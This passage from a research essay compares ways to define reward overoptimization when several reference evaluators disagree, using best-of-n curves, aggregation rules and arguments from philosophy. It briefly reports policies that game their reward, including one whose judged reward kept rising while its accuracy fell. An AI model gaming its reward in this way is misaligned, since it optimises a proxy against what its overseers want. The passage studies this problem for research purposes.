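Between d = 1 and d = 2, A's and B's scores rise while C's falls. The question of whether this disagreement is a reason to doubt A and B is a version of what philosophers call the problem of peer disagreement. In a 2007 paper, Adam Elga imagines two people who watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won, though before the race each thought the other an equally good judge. He argues that each should still consider the other just as likely to be right, because the disagreement itself is not evidence that either is the better judge.

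Suppose that each reference in the example is right 84% of the time about whether the outputs improved, that the references make independent errors, and that improvement and decline were equally likely beforehand. A and B's agreement alone would make it 97% likely that the outputs improved. C's dissent lowers this to 84%, so improvement is still much more likely than decline. The Dawid-Skene method works in much the same way, but also estimates each reference's accuracy.

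Thomas Kelly objected in 2010 that giving peers equal weight leaves out the evidence they were judging. If one peer assessed that evidence correctly, the evidence still supports that peer's conclusion, although the other's dissent should count for something. This gives a developer good reason to read the outputs as well as count the verdicts. The developer can check whether C's score fell because the summaries had started copying whole sentences. If so, C's verdict may deserve more weight than the other two.

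Both arguments assume that at least one of the peers is mistaken. If C just prefers short answers, its falling score is not evidence that A and B were wrong. Elga also thought that his view rarely applied to messy moral disputes, because people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as equally reliable. References with equal credentials or held-out accuracy could also disagree on too many related questions to be treated as peers.

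### A chosen aggregate

A developer can also leave the truth aside and choose a rule for combining the references. With weights w_i, the combined score is

M(d) = Σ w_i R_i(d)

and the policy is overoptimized once M starts to fall. This always gives a verdict, which is useful to a developer who has to release a single model. Averaging an ensemble's scores, as Coste and colleagues did in one of their methods, implies this definition, although they averaged proxies instead of references. Training on pooled verdicts implies it too, with the Borda count as the rule.

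With equal weights, M peaks at d = 1.8. Its peak is always an average of the individual peaks, weighted by w_iβ_i, so a reference whose score turns gently (small β) has little influence on when to stop. B has half the β of the others, so it has half as much influence as each of them, even though the three scores have equal weights.

The more serious problem is that the mean's peak depends on how each evaluator's scores are scaled. If we tripled all of C's scores, C would still rank every policy in the same order and peak at d = 1, but the mean would peak at d = 1.44, which takes 21 samples instead of 68. By changing the scales, a developer could move the mean's peak almost anywhere between d = 1 and d = 3.

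The Bradley-Terry model gives reward models a scale, but that scale reflects how predictable the labelers' choices are. A reward model trained on very consistent labels will have larger gaps between its scores, and therefore more influence on the mean, even if its labelers don't care more about the difference.

One reply is to agree on a common scale in advance. Gao and colleagues scale their gold scores to a variance of 1. Afrin and Shihab adjust each judge's scores on separate data before combining them, and warn that converting scores to ranks doesn't make it valid to add them. Agreeing on a scale helps, but there are several sensible ways to choose one. For example, if we scale each reference's curve so that its highest point is 1, the mean of the curves peaks at d = 1.35, or about 16 samples.

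Another option is a majority vote among the references, which doesn't depend on the scale of their scores. In the example, the majority is against optimizing past d = 2, because A's and C's scores both fall beyond that point. By Black's theorem, majority votes can't produce a cycle when each curve has a single peak. But a majority vote ignores how much each score changes. Moving from d = 1.9 to d = 2 raises A's score by only 0.002 and lowers C's by 0.038, yet their votes count equally.

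The rule for combining scores may hardly matter in some cases. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose the best of 32 answers from a small model to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and choosing by the lowest score gave one 10.8% of the time. No other rule they tried was detectably better or worse than the mean. Only about 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The judges were also all looking for the same right answers, whereas the choice of rule matters most when references have different standards.

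An aggregate also can't serve as the reference if the policy was trained on it. In one experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged whether a model's solutions to math problems were correct, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the average reward kept rising.

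### A separate verdict for each reference

Overoptimization could be defined separately for each reference, so that a policy is overoptimized for reference i whenever R_i(d) is falling. At d = 1.5, the policy would be overoptimized for C but not for A or B. This definition doesn't require deciding which reference is right.

Some existing work uses relative definitions. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy's hackability relative to one particular reference, and Eisenstein and colleagues use "overoptimization" for gains under one reward model that don't appear under another. Steiner's view fits a relative definition well, since it compares inferred values only with each other.

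Chua and colleagues give another reason to keep the verdicts separate. They say some responses lose a vote because they are bad, while others lose despite being valid within a particular cultural or historical frame, and a single combined score can't distinguish the two. They argue that future training methods should work across all the valid frames instead of choosing one.

A list of verdicts doesn't tell the developer when to stop, but some products may not need a single stopping point. In best-of-n sampling, n is adjustable, so a chatbot could draw 6 samples for users who share C's standard and more for everyone else. Drawing 22,000 samples for each response to a user like B would be far too expensive, but B's score is already 0.8 at 147 samples, compared with a maximum of 0.9. Varying n by user doesn't work for outputs that many people share, such as a public summary of a new law.

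Giving a separate verdict for each evaluator also assumes that every evaluator has a standard, even an annotator who clicked at random. Asking evaluators to judge the same outputs twice would screen out erratic evaluators but not consistently mistaken ones.

### Unanimity

A more cautious definition requires all the references to agree. The policy is overoptimized if every R_i(d) is falling, and not overoptimized if none is. If some scores are rising and others falling, the policy is in the indeterminate zone. In the example, this zone runs from d = 1 to d = 3, or from 6 to 22,000 samples.

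The philosopher Kit Fine proposed a similar treatment of vague words in a 1975 paper, *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but we could reasonably draw the line at 180 cm or at 183 cm. In Fine's theory, now called supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line, false if it is false wherever we could reasonably draw it, and otherwise neither. We can apply this to overoptimization by treating each reference as one reasonable way to make "better" precise.

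Some statements are still true inside the zone. The claim that the policy is overoptimized at d = 2.5 is neither true nor false, but the claim that if it is overoptimized at d = 2.5, it is also overoptimized at d = 2.8 is true, because it holds for all three references.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. A vague word such as "tall" has one meaning with unclear boundaries, while an ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as when "harmful" refers to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Better response" is both vague and ambiguous, because references may disagree about how much detail is too much or about whether detail matters at all. One of the paper's warnings about language models that interpret contested terms also applies here. If a model forces every borderline case into a definite category, people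 can no longer see which cases were borderline.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument about choices between policies and institutions. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), three children claim a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Sen thought impartial people could disagree about who should have the flute. But people who disagree about the best option can still agree that some options are worse than others. These shared judgments give a partial ordering, which ranks two options only if all the reasonable criteria agree.

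In the example, every reference ranks the policy at d = 1 above any with less optimization, and the policy at d = 3 above any with more. Between those points, more optimization always raises B's score and lowers C's. A developer can therefore rule out using fewer than 6 samples or more than 22,000 without choosing between the references. Picking a point in between means favouring some references over others, and this definition makes that explicit.

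Some researchers use unanimity to select individual preference pairs, as in *RMB*'s golden set, but none of the overoptimization experiments described above uses it to locate a peak.

The drawback is that this definition often leaves it undecided whether overoptimization has occurred. A range from 6 samples to 22,000 covers most of the choices a developer would realistically consider. The range also tends to widen as developers add references, so unanimity becomes rarer even though an average across the references becomes more precise. If the references' peaks follow a normal distribution, the expected distance between the lowest and highest is 1.7 standard deviations for 3 references, 3.1 for 10 and 5.0 for 100.

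One way to limit this is to require 90% agreement instead of unanimity. With many references, the zone then runs from about the 10th percentile of the peaks to the 90th and stops growing. This also keeps one outlying reference from stretching the zone, although the 90% threshold is arbitrary.

Sen suggested in 1970 that, when comparing welfare between people, we may not know the exact scale for comparing their gains but may be able to rule out extreme scales. Suppose the developer accepts equal weights but thinks C's scores should count for one to three times their face value. The mean then peaks between d = 1.44 and d = 1.8, so the indeterminate zone shrinks to the range from 21 to 68 samples. This seems to me the most useful compromise between a single average and full unanimity, if developers can defend the range of scales they choose.

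### The lowest-scoring reference

For some uses, it matters more to avoid a bad result by anyone's standard than to do well on average. The worst-case score is

W(d) = min R_i(d)

where the minimum is over the references, and the policy is overoptimized once W starts to fall. C has the lowest score at every point after the start, so W peaks at d = 1.

This definition guarantees that no reference scores the policy below its starting point as long as W is above zero. It also makes sense if one reference may detect a danger that the others miss. Coste and colleagues make this argument for their worst-case method, saying it protects against an overrated response as long as at least one ensemble member doesn't overrate it. Yan and colleagues also include a worst-case term in their training objective, and argue that over a long training run it is better for a reward model to score responses too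 low than too high. Both studies apply the minimum to proxies, so they only imply this definition.

Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each response, while Yan and colleagues first average each reward function's scores over the policy's responses and then take the lowest average. Suppose one reference gives two responses scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The lowest average is 0.5, but the average of the lowest scores is 0. A developer who reports a worst-case peak needs to say which method it used.

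The main objection is that one reference can stop optimization while the others are still improving. Stopping at d = 1 leaves A's score at 0.6 instead of 0.8 and B's at 0.5 instead of 0.9, to keep C's at 0.2. If C is an annotator with unusual taste, it is hard to see why that taste should decide when everyone else's improvements stop. Yan and colleagues point out that relying only on the worst case often gives mediocre results in every situation, and that the result depends heavily on which reward functions are in the set. Eisenstein and colleagues found in their experiments that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

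The choice of zero point can also change which reference gives the lowest score, just as it could change which type of person was worst off in the argument by Shirali and colleagues. If we add 0.5 to all of C's scores, B gives the lowest score until about d = 1.45, and W's peak moves there. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the median is also meaningless without a common zero point.

Yan and colleagues weaken the veto by mixing the worst-case score with the score from a main reward model. In a small demonstration, they weighted the main model 0.4 and the worst case 0.6. With the mean of A, B and C as the main score, this mixture peaks at d = 1.29, or about 13 samples.

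The developer could also use the worst case only as a limit, choosing the highest mean at which the policy still scores above its starting point on every reference. C sets that limit at d = 2, so the developer could stop at d = 1.8, where the mean peaks and C's score is still slightly positive at 0.07.

### Growing disagreement

The last definition treats disagreement itself as the sign of overoptimization. One way to measure it is the variance of the references' scores,

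V(d) = (1/k) Σ (R_i(d) − M(d))²

where k is the number of references and M is their mean. The policy is overoptimized once V rises above some limit.

Developers can calculate this without new human labels or a decision about which reference is right. It also fits the evidence from reward models, whose rankings diverged as Eisenstein and colleagues optimized policies more strongly. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses the spread of an ensemble's scores as a warning signal, on the grounds that when members disagree strongly, a policy quickly finds responses that some of them overrate and others don't. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes several studies that lower a response's reward when the ensemble's scores for it vary. Coste and colleagues did this by subtracting λ times the variance from the mean,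 and λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments. The same formula, applied to the average scores of A, B and C, peaks at about d = 1.6.

Steiner gives a more philosophical reason to avoid disagreement. He thinks that when reasonable models of what we want start to diverge, the idea of having preferences about the outcome is breaking down. He doubts that these strange cases include some wonderful outcome, and would rather an AI avoid them.

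But disagreement can grow when nothing has gone wrong. In the example, V starts at zero and rises from the first step. At d = 1 the standard deviation is already 0.17, even though the scores from all three references have risen the whole way. The references disagree only about how much better the outputs are. Without a limit on V, this definition would count almost any optimization as overoptimization, and it isn't clear how to choose the limit.

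We could instead count how many pairs of references disagree about the direction of change. No pairs disagree before d = 1, and two of the three pairs disagree between d = 1 and d = 3. After d = 3, the count returns to zero because all three scores are falling. The warning would therefore disappear just when every reference agrees that the policy is getting worse.

The more basic problem is that disagreement is not the same as error. Afrin and Shihab give formulas for J evaluators whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

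expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Disagreement and the variance of the average error add up to σ², the variance of each evaluator's error. If σ² stays the same, less disagreement therefore means more error in the average. With three evaluators, a σ² of 1 and independent errors, disagreement is 0.67 and the variance of the average error is 0.33. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.07 and the variance of the average error rises to 0.93. Agreement among similar reward models can therefore be a sign of shared error, as with the lists that every member of an ensemble overrated.

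Disagreement can also reflect taste. If C favors short answers and B favors long ones, their scores will diverge as answers get longer, even if each applies its own standard perfectly. Developers can check whether known preferences explain the disagreement. If C already favored shorter answers among the starting policy's outputs, and length explains most of the new disagreement, taste is the likely cause. Overoptimization is more plausible if references that used to agree now differ in ways that nothing about the outputs seems to explain. But even unexplained disagreement only gives developers a better reason to investigate, so I think growing disagreement works better as a warning than as a definition.

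### Past the peak or worse than the start

So far, a policy has counted as overoptimized once the relevant score starts to fall. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a closely related term, reward hacking, which instead requires the policy to do worse on the true reward than the base policy it started from. By this definition, a mediocre policy that still improves on the base policy hasn't necessarily hacked the reward.

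They also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. In one of their examples, a designer uses average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes, which is reasonable because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Without this condition, optimizing a proxy unrelated to the true reward would also count as reward hacking. With several references, a proxy could meet the condition for one and fail it for another. If C's score had fallen from the first step, it would be more natural to conclude that the proxy never measured what C cares about.

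On the best-of-n curve, a score returns to its starting level at twice the distance to its peak, so C falls below its start after d = 2, A after d = 4 and B after d = 6. At d = 2.5, A's score is past its peak but still above its start, at 0.75, while B's is still rising and C's is negative. The policy is therefore overoptimized for both A and C by the peak criterion, but only for C by the starting-point criterion.

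| Definition | Past the peak from d = | Worse than the start from d = |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden truth, if the errors cancel out | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Mean, with C's scores tripled | 1.44 | 2.9 |
| Majority | 2 | 4 |
| Separate verdicts | A 2, B 3, C 1 | A 4, B 6, C 2 |
| Unanimity | 3, indeterminate from 1 | 6, indeterminate from 2 |
| Lowest-scoring reference | 1 | 2 |
| Growing disagreement | Depends on the limit | Does not apply |

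The peak criterion helps a developer decide when to stop optimizing, while the starting-point criterion helps them decide whether to use the optimized policy at all. In best-of-n experiments, the second criterion may rarely apply. The longest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 samples, which corresponds to d = 3.2. At that point only C would score the policy below its start, and A would do so only at 24 million samples. The starting point matters more in reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further.

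### What to report

All six definitions require every reference to score the same outputs at several levels of optimization. Researchers also need to report how precisely they located each peak, because the curves are nearly flat at the top. A's score stays within 0.05 of its maximum from d = 1.5 to d = 2.5, or from about 25 samples to 1,400. If the difference between two policies' scores on each prompt has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 1,600 prompts for a gap of 0.05 to reach two standard errors. With fewer prompts, two references could appear to have different peaks by chance.

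| Definition | What else to report |
|---|---|
| Hidden truth | The outside evidence used to check the references, and reasons to think it doesn't share their errors |
| Chosen aggregate | The rule, the weights and the scaling, chosen before seeing the results, and how far the peak moves under other reasonable choices |
| Separate verdicts | Each reference's curve, and how often it gives the same verdict on the same outputs |
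| Unanimity | Which references were included and why, the level of agreement required, and both ends of the indeterminate zone |
| Lowest-scoring reference | Which reference is lowest at each level, the common zero point and scale, and whether the minimum is taken for each response or after averaging |
| Growing disagreement | The measure and its limit, the disagreement on the starting policy's outputs, and how much of the increase known differences in taste can explain |

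If researchers publish each reference's score for every response, readers can work out most of these verdicts themselves, including under definitions the researchers didn't choose. Averages alone don't allow this, because curves as different as those of A, B and C can have the same mean as three identical curves.
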